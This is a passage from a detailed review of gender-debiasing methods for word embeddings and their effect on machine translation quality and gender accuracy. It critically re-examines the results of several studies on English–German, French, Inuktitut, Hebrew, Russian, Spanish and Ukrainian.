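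Their other correction, All-but-the-Top, comes from Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, who noticed that all the vectors in an embedding share a large common part. Much of what remains lies along a few directions. The method removes both:

1. Subtract the average μ of all word vectors: x′ = x − μ.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions u₁, u₂, … along which the new vectors vary most.
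3. Remove the first D of these directions: x″ = x′ − Σ (uᵢ · x′)uᵢ, summing from i = 1 to D.

Mu and Viswanath recommend removing about one direction for every 100 dimensions. Hirasawa and Komachi removed three from their 300-dimensional vectors.

Step 3 uses the same kind of projection as hard debiasing, but the directions come from the whole vocabulary instead of gendered word pairs. These directions mostly reflect how common a word is.

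Mu and Viswanath wanted to spread the vectors more evenly in all directions. On their measure of evenness, where 1 is perfect, GloVe vectors went from 0.065 to 0.6. The vectors' score on SimLex-999, which measures agreement with human judgments of word similarity, also rose from 40.8 to 45.0. Like INLP's gain on the same test, this increase suggests that removing directions can improve an embedding for reasons unrelated to gender.

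### Where the gain of 1.62 points came from

Hirasawa and Komachi trained four kinds of translation model on Multi30K, a collection of image captions in several languages. One uses only text. The doubly-attentive model attends to the sentence and the image separately as it generates each word. IMAGINATION learns to predict features of the image from the sentence as an extra task, and VAG-NET combines the two approaches.

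Each model started from random vectors or from vectors pre-trained on Wikipedia, with or without one of the corrections. The BLEU scores are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than those from the 2019 English–Spanish experiment, which trained each model once. The table shows the results with GloVe vectors. Its last two columns compare the corrected vectors with ordinary ones, which serve as a control.

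| Model | Random vectors | GloVe | GloVe with All-but-the-Top | Effect of All-but-the-Top | Effect of localized centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | | | |
| Text only | 34.57 | 35.49 | 35.98 | +0.49 | −0.16 |
| Doubly-attentive | 33.50 | 34.06 | 34.77 | +0.71 | −0.69 |
| IMAGINATION | 34.97 | 35.74 | 36.59 | +0.85 | +0.18 |
| VAG-NET | 35.55 | 36.01 | 36.36 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
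| **English–French** | | | | | |
| Text only | 57.15 | 58.14 | 58.24 | +0.10 | −0.38 |
| Doubly-attentive | 54.85 | 56.25 | 56.12 | −0.13 | −1.67 |
| IMAGINATION | 57.38 | 57.89 | 58.10 | +0.21 | −0.24 |
| VAG-NET | 57.78 | 58.45 | 57.94 | −0.51 | −1.14 |

The headline gain for German is the difference between IMAGINATION with random vectors and the same model with corrected GloVe vectors. It has two parts:

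36.59 − 34.97 = (35.74 − 34.97) + (36.59 − 35.74) = 0.77 + 0.85

So a little under half of the gain came from using pre-trained vectors at all, and the rest came from All-but-the-Top.

The abstract also reports a gain of up to 1.40 points for French. This gain comes from replacing random vectors with ordinary GloVe vectors in the doubly-attentive model, which raised the score from 54.85 to 56.25. It involves no debiasing, and All-but-the-Top lowered the score slightly.

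Localized centering lowered BLEU in seven of the eight comparisons, by as much as 1.67 points. Hirasawa and Komachi suggest that subtracting the average of each vector's neighbors leaves very short vectors, and that further training may then break the relations between them.

All-but-the-Top did better, raising BLEU in all four German comparisons by an average of 0.60 points, but in French it made almost no difference on average (−0.08). The German gains are probably not luck. If the scores of single runs had a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, and all four German gains are at least twice that. But the 0.51-point loss in one French comparison would also be hard to attribute to chance. Hirasawa and Komachi don't report how much the runs varied, and with such a small training set the standard deviation could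 be larger than 0.2.

It's unclear why German benefited more. Hirasawa and Komachi point out that the German captions contain more distinct words than the French ones (18,722 compared with 11,219), which makes German vectors harder to learn from scratch. That would be a reason for pre-trained vectors to help German more, but ordinary GloVe vectors helped French slightly more (by 0.89 points on average, compared with 0.68), so the difference between the languages came from the correction.

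There is also little evidence that the German gains came from reducing hubness. Hirasawa and Komachi did not measure hubness before or after the corrections. They suggested that hubness might be one reason translation systems handle rare words badly, but when they measured VAG-NET's accuracy by word frequency, they found no consistent improvement for rare words. All-but-the-Top changes several properties of the vectors at once, including their average and how evenly they are spread, and any of these changes could have made training easier.

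The results also depend on the embedding. With or without the corrections, every system that started from word2vec or FastText vectors, two alternatives to GloVe, scored lower than the same model with random vectors.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to other systems. The English training text has only about 378,000 words, roughly a thousandth of the English text in the English–Spanish experiment, so pre-trained vectors could help more. Most current systems also split words into subword tokens, but the main experiments used whole words because many subword tokens would have had no pre-trained vector.

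Hirasawa and Komachi show that changing the geometry of word vectors can sometimes raise BLEU, but they did not try to remove gender stereotypes or test whether their changes did so.

### Do the two kinds of bias overlap?

All-but-the-Top could remove some gender information by accident. If g is the gender direction, with length 1, then removing a direction u changes a word's position on g as follows:

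g · x″ = g · x′ − (u · x′)(u · g)

If u and g are perpendicular, u · g is zero and the word's position on the gender direction stays the same. The more the two directions overlap, the more the position changes. Hirasawa and Komachi do not report the overlap for their vectors.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, found that word frequency affects how word vectors represent gender. They trained GloVe vectors, then retrained them after adding copies of sentences containing "boy", which raised the word's frequency without changing its contexts. The difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angle to the other gender differences also changed. The frequency of the words used to define the gender direction can therefore distort what hard debiasing removes.

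Their method, Double-Hard Debias, therefore removes one frequency-related direction before applying hard debiasing:

1. Subtract the average vector and find the principal components, as in All-but-the-Top.
2. Remove one component, apply hard debiasing, and check how well an automatic clustering program can still separate the 500 most male-biased words from the 500 most female-biased ones.
3. Repeat this for each component, and keep the version in which the program does worst.

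The best choice was the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec. All-but-the-Top with three directions would remove the second component but not the eighth.

The clusters matched gender 100% of the time with ordinary GloVe vectors, 62.1% after hard debiasing and 55.5% after Double-Hard Debias, where 50% is chance. For word2vec, the figures were 99.3%, 74.3% and 52.3%. However, Wang and colleagues chose the component that gave the lowest score on this same test, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

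A fairer test used the vectors in a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. On one type of sentence, the F1 gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 29.0 points with ordinary GloVe vectors, 19.7 after hard debiasing and 7.7 after Double-Hard Debias. On another type, the gaps were 15.2, 2.3 and 0.9 points. Accuracy on ordinary text barely changed, from 66.5 with ordinary vectors to 66.4 with Double-Hard Debias.

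The association tests with names that Gonen and Goldberg had used, known as WEAT (Word Embedding Association Test), showed almost no additional benefit. For a word w, let s(w) be its average cosine similarity to the men's names minus its average similarity to the women's names. The effect size for career and family words is then

d = (average s of career words − average s of family words) / (standard deviation of s over all these words)

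An effect size of zero means no difference, and a larger positive value means a stronger association of men with careers and women with family. Hard debiasing reduced the effect size from 1.81 to 1.55, and Double-Hard Debias reduced it to 1.53.

These results suggest that removing a frequency direction can make hard debiasing more effective. They don't show that All-but-the-Top reduces gender bias on its own, because Wang and colleagues applied hard debiasing after every removal. Without that step, the gender direction would remain in the vectors, perhaps in a cleaner form. It's therefore unlikely that reduced gender bias contributed much to the German BLEU gains. Wang and colleagues didn't test translation, and only a gender test on the systems that produced those gains could rule out a contribution.

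### Gender-debiased vectors for Inuktitut

Few published studies have trained a translation model that starts from gender-debiased vectors. Besides the English–Spanish experiment, one example is *Challenges and Issue of Gender Bias in Under-Represented Languages* (Le, Hansal and Sadat, 2023). It followed the English–Spanish approach for Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, using about 1.3 million sentence pairs from the debates of Nunavut's legislature.

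Inuktitut has no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she". Its words can also be very long. For example, a single word can mean "I can't hear very well."

Le and colleagues trained word vectors on the debates and tested hard debiasing and two other methods of debiasing them. Sent-Debias places gendered words in sentences to estimate the directions to remove. The other method trains a network to produce new vectors from which it can reconstruct the words' dictionary definitions, on the assumption that definitions are less stereotyped than ordinary text. Le and colleagues do not specify which of the three methods produced the vectors for the translation systems.

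They also tested word alignment, which gives the model information about which source and target words correspond. This has nothing to do with gender, and an earlier study, *Towards a Low-Resource NMT for Indigenous Languages in Canada* (2021), had already used it for Inuktitut without debiased vectors. The BLEU scores were:

| System | Inuktitut to English | English to Inuktitut |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.00 | 16.5 |
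| Word alignment | 35.93 | 19.30 |
| Debiased vectors | 32.76 | 18.34 |
| Word alignment and debiased vectors | 36.61 | 20.5 |

Used alone, the debiased vectors lowered BLEU by 2.24 points for translation into English and raised it by 1.84 points for translation into Inuktitut. The combined system scored higher than word alignment alone, by 0.68 points into English and 1.20 points into Inuktitut.

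None of these differences can show the effect of debiasing, because the study has no matched control. Le and colleagues suggest that the drop in BLEU when translating into English came from the limited vocabulary of the pre-trained vectors. If so, ordinary vectors with the same vocabulary would probably have caused a similar drop.

Le and colleagues list the combined system as a single model with both features, but they call it an ensemble of all the models when they discuss its score of 36.61. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, which often raises BLEU by itself, so the gains of 0.68 and 1.20 points could come from the averaging.

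The gain into Inuktitut also depends on an unusually low baseline. Le and colleagues attribute their baseline of 16.5 to *The Nunavut Hansard Inuktitut–English Parallel Corpus 3.0 with Preliminary Machine Translation Results* (Joanis, Knowles and colleagues, 2020). The neural system in that paper did score 35.0 into English, but it scored 20.3 into Inuktitut. The 16.5 came from an older type of system, based on phrase statistics and trained on a smaller part of the data.

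Le and colleagues may have trained their own baseline and got the same number by coincidence. But if 20.3 is the right comparison, the debiased vectors alone lowered BLEU by about 2 points in both directions, and the combined system gained only 0.2 points when translating into Inuktitut. This assumes both studies used the same test sentences and prepared them the same way.

BLEU is also a poor measure for Inuktitut. Joanis and colleagues point out that one wrong suffix lowers the score as much as a completely wrong word. Because one Inuktitut word can be a whole sentence, a translation with a small error can score no better than one with the wrong meaning.

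### Did debiasing work in the Inuktitut study?

Le and colleagues used WEAT to check whether their methods had removed bias from the vectors. They report values of 0.034 before debiasing, 0.385 after hard debiasing, 0.377 after Sent-Debias and 0.527 after the dictionary method. They describe these values as effect sizes and conclude that the dictionary method worked best.

But a larger effect size means more bias, as Wang and colleagues state when they use the test. Taken literally, the results mean that all three methods made the vectors more biased. The same researchers had reported a similar rise a year earlier in *Indigenous Language Revitalization and the Dilemma of Gender Bias* (Hansal, Le and Sadat, 2022), from 0.0338 before debiasing to between 0.377 and 0.499 afterward, and called the debiasing effective. They list 0.377 as the result for INLP, but the 2023 study lists it for Sent-Debias.

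The numbers may be p-values, which both studies mention in their captions. A p-value of 0.034 would mean that the association with gender was statistically significant before debiasing, and values of 0.377 or more would mean that it no longer was. This would fit the researchers' conclusion that the methods worked, but it wouldn't support their ranking, because a higher p-value doesn't mean that a method removed more bias.

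To study gender in the translations, Le and colleagues report how often each system got the pronouns "he", "him", "his", "she" and "her" right. For translation into English, the combined system had the highest BLEU score but got "she" right least often, at 8.33%. The system with only debiased vectors had the lowest BLEU score and got "she" right most often, at 22.22%.

This result probably rests on very few words. The scores for "she" are all consistent with 36 occurrences, and the scores for "her" with 62. If those totals are right, the combined system got "she" right 3 times and the system with debiased vectors got it right 8 times. Across both words, the system with debiased vectors got 15 of 98 right, the same number as the baseline. The baseline and the system with debiased vectors each got about half of the masculine pronouns right.

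Even these scores don't measure gender accuracy the way WinoMT does. An Inuktitut sentence about a member of the legislature usually doesn't indicate the member's gender, so a system that translates one sentence at a time often has no basis for choosing between "he" and "she". The English transcript has "she" because the people in the room knew who the member was.

Le and colleagues also give pronoun scores for translation into Inuktitut, such as 22.22% for "she" with the debiased vectors. It's unclear what these scores measure, because a correct Inuktitut translation contains no word that distinguishes "she" from "he".

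## What happens when the embeddings of a finished translation model are debiased?

The English–Spanish and Inuktitut studies debiased word vectors before training their translation models. Training could then restore the gender associations, and chance differences between training runs could hide any effect. Editing the vectors of a finished model avoids both problems, because no further training changes the debiased vectors and the unedited model from the same training run serves as an exact control.

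In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024), Bar Iluz, Yanai Elazar and colleagues debiased the embeddings of finished translation models. With the best settings, gender accuracy rose by a few percentage points in German and Hebrew but hardly changed in Russian. BLEU fell, though only slightly with two of the three methods.

### Methods, tables and tokens

Iluz and colleagues used OPUS-MT, a family of freely available Transformers trained on text from the web. They took the models that translate from English into German, Hebrew and Russian, and varied three things:

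- **The method.** They tested hard debiasing, which removes the gender direction, INLP, which removes a series of directions that predict gender, and LEACE, which gives the masculine and feminine groups the same average vector.
- **The table.** They edited the encoder input, the decoder input or the decoder output.
- **The tokens.** They edited every token in the vocabulary, all the tokens that make up the names of professions, or only the professions that the model stores as a single token.

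Editing the decoder requires a gender direction in the target language, so native speakers translated the ten word pairs that define the direction and replaced pairs such as "Mary" and "John" with local equivalents. They also translated the list of professions.

The researchers measured gender accuracy on the 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences in WinoMT. They computed BLEU on 3,003 news sentences for German, 1,997 news sentences for Russian, and 1,000 TED talk sentences for Hebrew.

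### Which words to edit

Debiasing every token garbled the translations so badly that Iluz and colleagues left these results out. Editing only professions worked better. The table shows the highest gender accuracy that either hard debiasing or INLP reached in any of the embedding tables:

| Tokens edited | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| All tokens in profession names | 60.9% | 48.3% | 41.0% |
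| Single-token professions only | 61.9% | 48.4% | 41.2% |

The best gains were 4.2 percentage points for German, 2.8 for Hebrew and 0.2 for Russian, or about 67, 44 and 3 sentences. (The paper's text gives the German gain as 3.7 points, which doesn't match its table.)

Iluz and colleagues conclude that it's best to edit only single-token professions. They suggest that the pieces of a split word don't carry the same gender information as the whole word. Pieces also occur in other words, so if a model stores "doctor" as "doc" and "tor", an edit to "tor" could also affect "tractor". But the evidence comes mostly from German, where leaving split words alone gained another 16 sentences, compared with only two or three in Hebrew and Russian.

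They attribute the poor result for Russian to its many word endings, which leave fewer professions as single tokens. The share is 59% in Russian, 65% in Hebrew and 83% in German. This can't be the whole explanation, because Russian is close to Hebrew on this measure. If the gain were proportional to this share, Russian would have gained about 2.5 points, based on the Hebrew result, instead of 0.2.

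Russian usage may be a better explanation. Russian speakers often use a masculine noun for a woman's profession, such as "vrach" (doctor). The feminine "vrachikha" is considered rude, and the verb can still show that the doctor is a woman. A test that checks for a feminine noun will count some natural Russian translations as errors, and debiasing can't correct those.

### Which table to edit

The best table to edit depended on the method. These scores are averages over the three languages:

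| Table edited | Hard debiasing | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Encoder input | 49.6% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
| Decoder input | 48.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Decoder output | 48.0% | 50.7% | 53.8% |

Hard debiasing helped only at the encoder input, where it raised accuracy by 1.5 points. INLP and LEACE lowered accuracy there by almost 5 points but raised it in the decoder. LEACE had the largest gain, 5.7 points. Editing several tables at once did not change these findings.

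The two sets of results are slightly inconsistent. The best scores for hard debiasing and INLP in the previous table average 50.5%, but INLP at the decoder output averages 50.7% in this one. An average of the best scores can't be lower than the average for any single setting, so at least one figure must be slightly wrong or come from a setting that the paper doesn't describe.

Hard debiasing has the same scores for both decoder tables, and so does LEACE. This would happen if OPUS-MT stored the two as one shared table, as in the design by Press and Wolf. The small difference for INLP could then come from chance in training its classifiers. Iluz and colleagues treat the tables as separate and don't discuss sharing.

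### Is hard debiasing nonlinear?

Iluz and colleagues suggest that INLP and LEACE work best at the decoder output because both are linear and no nonlinear layers follow the output table. They describe hard debiasing as nonlinear because it uses principal component analysis.

This explanation is doubtful. Principal component analysis only chooses the gender direction g. Hard debiasing then subtracts the part of each vector that lies along g, just as each step of INLP does with its own direction. This subtraction is linear, since applying it to the sum of two vectors gives the sum of the two results. The only nonlinear part of this step is rescaling each vector to length 1, which doesn't change its direction. LEACE is also linear once the vectors are centered.

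According to *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Vargas and Cotterell built a nonlinear version of hard debiasing in 2020 and found that it was no better than the linear original.

The results for LEACE don't fit the explanation either. LEACE did as well at the decoder input, which comes before all the decoder's nonlinear layers, as it did at the output. But if the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, the experiment can't separate the effects of debiasing at each.

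A simpler explanation is that the edited words differ. Hard debiasing was designed for gender-neutral words, which include most English names for professions. In the decoder, the edited words are German, Hebrew or Russian nouns that are masculine or feminine. LEACE and INLP may change the balance between those forms more than hard debiasing does. Iluz and colleagues did not test this.

### Anti-stereotypical sentences are only half the test

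A higher score on anti-stereotypical sentences doesn't prove that a model follows the source more closely. Suppose a model gets the gender right in 75% of pro-stereotypical sentences and 48% of anti-stereotypical ones. If an edit made it choose every gender at random, both scores would be about 50%. The anti-stereotypical score would rise by about 2 points even though the model had stopped using the source pronoun.

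This matters most for LEACE in the decoder, where erasing gender can also weaken the gender stated in the source. Iluz and colleagues report gender accuracy only for anti-stereotypical sentences, so it's unclear how much of the 5.7-point gain was offset by lower accuracy on pro-stereotypical ones. The average of 53.8% is only slightly above chance.

### The effect on BLEU

Iluz and colleagues report that BLEU drops slightly with hard debiasing and LEACE, and more with INLP. They chart the changes but don't give the values. They conclude that INLP removes information the model needs, while hard debiasing and LEACE preserve more of it.

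This is better evidence than the BLEU scores from the 2019 study, and it does not support the idea that removing gender information improves translation quality in general.

But small losses in BLEU are also weak evidence that the edits are harmless. If an edit changes only the embeddings of profession names, most sentences in a news test set will contain none of the edited words.

### A check by hand in Hebrew

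Iluz and colleagues also checked one setting by hand: Hebrew, with hard debiasing of single-token professions at the encoder input. The edit changed 184 of the 1,584 translations. The changes were as follows:

| Effect on the profession that the test scores | Share of changed translations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender corrected | 32% | 59 |
| Right gender made wrong | 3% | 6 |
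| No effect on its gender | 65% | 120 |

The net gain is about 53 sentences, or 3.3 percentage points. The best automatic gain for Hebrew in the first table was slightly smaller, at 2.8 points, so the automatic test did not overestimate the improvement.

Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If each of the 65 changes had been equally likely to be a correction or an error, the net result would typically be about 8 sentences in either direction. The Russian gain of about three sentences, however, could easily be due to chance, especially since it comes from the best of several settings.

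The hand check covers only the method and table that changed the translations most in this setting, so it leaves out LEACE, which had the largest gains. The researchers also don't mention hiding from the annotators which translation was debiased.

Their significance tests leave similar gaps. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of sentences that only the debiased model gets right with the number that only the original gets right. A significant result indicates that the two models differ, but the debiased model may be the worse one. The strongest result in the tables, for the encoder input, combines a gain from hard debiasing with a much larger loss from INLP. They report significant results for hard debiasing and INLP, but no separate result for LEACE.

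The result for INLP is also puzzling. Its gains and losses nearly cancel across the three tables, so its average accuracy is 48.0%, compared with 48.1% for the original models. Pooling all those results shouldn't give a significant difference, so the test may cover only some of them.

Some of the changes didn't affect the scored profession but altered the gender of the other person in the sentence. In "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit," the translation of "salesperson" stayed the same, but the translation of "auditor" changed from masculine to feminine. The source doesn't give the auditor's gender, so this change is neither a correction nor an error, and gender accuracy can't measure it.

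### The same edit in more languages

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) applied the setting from the Hebrew check to more OPUS-MT models. The paper is the published version of their 2025 preprint, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*. The table shows the results before and after debiasing. The COMET scores come from news and other general test sets.

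| Target language | COMET | Accuracy, pro-stereotypical | Accuracy, anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.90 → 84.86 | 67.95% → 68.13% | 52.10% → 52.95% |
| French | 83.56 → 83.55 | 64.27% → 64.79% | 46.55% → 48.10% |
| Ukrainian | 70.79 → 70.79 | 45.34% → 46.12% | 34.20% → 34.15% |
| Russian | 79.37 → 79.36 | 48.57% → 48.42% | 33.27% → 33.38% |

The paper presents the figures in the pro-stereotypical column as accuracy on all sentences that state a gender. This is probably a labeling error, because a more detailed table in its appendix gives the same figures for both groups. The overall scores show which label is right. WinoMT has 1,584 pro-stereotypical sentences, 1,584 anti-stereotypical ones and 720 others. For the original Spanish model, which scored 33.96% on the remaining group, this gives

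(1,584 × 67.95 + 1,584 × 52.10 + 720 × 33.96) / 3,888 = 55.20

which is exactly the published overall score. The same calculation works for 15 of the 16 systems in the table.

The reported changes in gender accuracy, from −0.15 to +0.78 points, therefore seem to apply only to pro-stereotypical sentences. On anti-stereotypical sentences, accuracy rose by 0.85 points in Spanish and 1.55 in French, and hardly changed in Ukrainian or Russian. The accuracy gap between the two groups narrowed by 0.7 points in Spanish, 1.0 in French and 0.3 in Russian, but widened by 0.8 in Ukrainian.

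In Spanish and French, accuracy rose on both pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, so the improvement didn't come from choosing genders at random. But the gain was small, about 13 more correct anti-stereotypical sentences in Spanish and 25 in French, and accuracy on the two kinds of sentence still differed by more than 15 points in both languages.

For Russian, the two studies' results differ more for the original model than for the effect of debiasing. Iluz and colleagues measured 41.0% for the original model on anti-stereotypical sentences, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured 33.3%. Different versions of the model or of the grammar tool could explain this gap. Whatever the cause, comparing scores between the studies would be misleading.

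The choice of model mattered far more than debiasing the embeddings. Tower+, a newer language model with 9 billion parameters, scored 88.1% on the anti-stereotypical sentences in Spanish, 75.1% in French, 59.0% in Ukrainian and 52.7% in Russian. Its accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences was about the same.

COMET changed by at most 0.04 points in the four languages. The published version adds German, Italian and Greek, where COMET fell by 0.06, 0.07 and 0.51 points. As with BLEU, these averages come mostly from sentences that the edit would not affect. The changes were somewhat larger on 100 professionally translated WinoMT sentences, all of which name a profession, and ranged from −0.37 in Ukrainian to +0.23 in Russian.

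Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used mGeNTE, a set of 1,500 sentences that wasn't designed around stereotypes. Half of them state a person's gender. Debiasing corrected a net two of these 750 sentences in Spanish and one in Greek, made two worse in German, and made no difference in Italian.

### Measuring uncertainty about gender

Staliūnaitė and colleagues argue that an unbiased model should be uncertain when the source leaves gender open, and more uncertain than when the source states the gender.

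They measured this by drawing 128 random translations of each sentence, using the model's own probabilities. The simplest of their measures is gender entropy:

H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

where p is the share of translations in which the person is a woman. It is 0 if all the translations use the same gender and 1 if they are evenly split. (The base of the logarithm only sets the scale.)

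High entropy is desirable only when the source doesn't specify the person's gender. If the source states that the person is a woman and the model uses the feminine in 43 of 128 translations, the entropy is 0.92. If the model improves to 55 correct translations, the entropy rises to 0.99. If all 128 are correct, it falls to 0.

Their main measure also captures differences in verbs and adjectives. It compares whole translations using a similarity score S, which is 1 for identical sentences and lower for different ones:

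H = average over y of [−log (average over y′ of S(y, y′))]

Here y and y′ both run over the sampled translations. If all of them are identical, every similarity is 1 and H is 0. The more they differ, the higher H becomes. They then compare sentences with stated and open gender:

ΔH = (H_stated − H_open) / [(H_stated + H_open) / 2]

A negative value is desirable because it means that the model varies more when gender is open. The results before and after debiasing were:

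| Target language | H, gender stated | H, gender open | ΔH | Gender entropy, gender open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 → 0.97 | 1.12 → 0.89 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.13 → 0.16 |
| French | 1.79 → 1.21 | 1.43 → 1.08 | 0.20 → 0.11 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 → 1.98 | 2.16 → 2.15 | −0.10 → −0.09 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Russian | 1.56 → 1.05 | 1.68 → 0.97 | −0.08 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.06 |

Staliūnaitė and colleagues say the lower ΔH in Spanish and French is the expected effect of debiasing. But the Spanish change is tiny, and in Russian ΔH crossed zero in the undesirable direction. In all three languages, translations of open-gender sentences became more alike overall.

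The results for gender entropy are slightly better. It rose in all four languages when the source didn't state the gender, so the models' choices became a little less one-sided. But it remained close to zero, so the models still gave most of these sentences the same gender in nearly every sample. Gender also varied more when the source stated it than when it didn't, the opposite of what an unbiased model would do.

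A change in ΔH is hard to interpret because the main measure counts every difference between translations, including wording choices unrelated to gender. A related score based on the same similarities correlated strongly with gender accuracy on WinoMT (a rank correlation of −0.84, where a lower score is better), but not significantly on mGeNTE. Neither comparison covers sentences with open gender.

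### The Ukrainian mechanic

One example shows how an edit can replace one default with another. The researchers translated three versions of the sentence "The mechanic called to inform someone that he had completed the repair," using "he," "she," and "they."

When the pronoun was "she", the original Spanish model used the feminine "mecánica" in 43 of 128 translations, and the debiased model used it in 55. In Ukrainian, the number of feminine translations rose from 72 to 128. The number hardly changed in French, and the Russian models never used a feminine form.

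When the pronoun was "they", the original models translated the mechanic as a man every time in all four languages. Debiasing did not change this in Spanish, French or Russian, but in Ukrainian it made the mechanic a woman in every translation.

The Ukrainian model therefore improved on the "she" sentence but remained just as one-sided on the "they" sentence, where its gender entropy was 0 both before and after debiasing. A feminine default for mechanics goes against the stereotype but still assigns one gender to every mechanic whose gender the source leaves open.

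It's also unclear whether the debiased model still uses the pronoun to determine the mechanic's gender, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues don't report how often it translated the mechanic as a woman when the source pronoun was "he". If it always did, it would have achieved its perfect result for "she" without using the pronoun.

The model's probabilities may have changed less than the counts did, because the sampling procedure discards any next token with a probability below 0.2. If debiasing lowered the masculine word's probability from 0.85 to 0.15, the samples could go from entirely masculine to entirely feminine.

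Staliūnaitė and colleagues write that their measure flags this case as an increase in bias. Their published values for the sentence show the opposite. Before debiasing, H was 2.41 for "he", 2.75 for "she" and 2.38 for "they". Afterward, it was 1.57, 2.05 and 2.03. Averaging "he" and "she" for stated gender gives

before: ΔH = (2.58 − 2.38) / 2.48 ≈ 0.08

after: ΔH = (1.81 − 2.03) / 1.92 ≈ −0.11

The debiased model looks less biased by this measure, but the translations all used the same gender when the pronoun was "they". Because they varied in other ways, the measure hides this, and a direct count of masculine and feminine forms is more informative.

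Hard debiasing does not prevent this kind of overcorrection. It sets the position of "mechanic" on the gender direction to zero in the encoder's input table, but this doesn't make the decoder choose each gender half the time. The layers in between were trained with the original vector, so the edited one can still skew the translation toward either gender.

The edit had its largest overall effect on gender in Ukrainian, where the share of masculine forms among the scored professions fell by 8.41%, compared with 0.88% to 2.49% in the other three languages. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the Ukrainian model is less stable because it had less training data. Even with fewer masculine forms, accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences did not rise, and the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences grew.

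A model can use more feminine forms without stereotyping less. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (2024) reports a similar result for models that also read the surrounding sentences. When translating professions from English into German and French, these models used feminine forms significantly more often than models that translated one sentence at a time, but the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases stayed the same or grew.

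## Why do stereotyped translations remain after the embeddings are debiased?

After hard debiasing, OPUS-MT's accuracy in Spanish and French was still more than 15 percentage points lower on anti-stereotypical sentences than on pro-stereotypical ones. This gap may remain because training restores the stereotypes, or because the output depends only loosely on the embeddings. The model may also tend to use masculine forms whatever the profession, partly because feminine forms are rare in its training text, or it may fail to identify whom "her" refers to.

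Experiments on translation models provide evidence for the masculine preference, the effect of rare forms and the trouble with pronouns, but none used debiased embeddings. The evidence for relearning comes from other tasks, so relearning is still a conjecture for translation.

### Relearning during training

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà did not report measuring the debiased vectors after training in their 2019 English–Spanish experiment, so we don't know whether training reintroduced stereotypes into them.

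Gupta, Ramesh and Singh (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation*, made a related comparison. They applied four tests of gender association to the vectors that a Hindi–English Transformer had learned, and to ready-made vectors for the same languages:

| Test | English, ready-made | English, translation model | Hindi, ready-made | Hindi, translation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
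| WEAT (lower means less bias) | 0.638 | 0.327 | 0.273 | 0.182 |
| RND (lower means less bias) | 0.107 | 0.066 | 0.169 | 0.031 |
| RNSB (lower means less bias) | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| ECT (higher means less bias) | 0.744 | 0.541 | 0.845 | 0.299 |

WEAT and RND, which compare distances between words, show less bias in the translation model's vectors, while RNSB, which relies on a classifier, and ECT, which compares rankings of words, show more. The results conflict in both languages. Gupta and colleagues caution that many of the test words were rare in the translation data. At most, the results show that vectors learned for translation have gender associations of their own. Because neither set of vectors had been debiased, the comparison doesn't test whether a model relearns bias.

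Outside translation, *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) followed debiased language models through up to 5,500 steps of further training on other tasks. Bias in their output rose on every task, which the researchers attribute to the models relearning it. But bias also rose in models that had never been debiased. Until a model can do a task, there is little room for its output to differ between men and women, so part of the increase may come from learning the task. Jin and colleagues had argued in 2021 that further training does not undo debiasing.

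Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) showed in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* that bias can also return when the vectors stay fixed. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and tried to reduce bias by changing the training data. Then they froze the language model and retrained only the final layer on the original data.

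To measure output bias, they correlated the percentage of women in each occupation with the difference between women and men in how often the model recognizes that occupation. A correlation of zero means no relation. They also measured how easily a classifier could read gender from the vectors, with a higher score meaning it was easier.

| Training data | Ease of reading gender | Output bias | Output bias after retraining the final layer |
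|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by leaving out biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Leaving out biographies cut output bias by more than half, but it didn't significantly change how much gender information the vectors contained. Retraining one layer then brought most of the bias back. If translation models behave the same way, freezing debiased vectors would not fully prevent relearning, because the layers above could learn stereotypes from the remaining gender information.

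But relearning can't be the whole explanation. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* did no training after editing the embeddings, and many of the gender errors remained.

### How closely output follows the vectors

Debiasing embeddings makes sense only if less bias in the vectors leads to less bias in the output. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with hundreds of trained systems.

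They started with word2vec and fastText vectors and made some versions more biased and others less. They did this either by removing up to 5% of the sentences from the training text or by using an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which can, for example, push "she" away from "housekeeper" and pull it toward "analyst". They then froze the vectors and used them in systems for coreference resolution (deciding which person a pronoun refers to) and hate speech detection. For each setting, they correlated WEAT scores with the difference in the system's precision or recall between groups.

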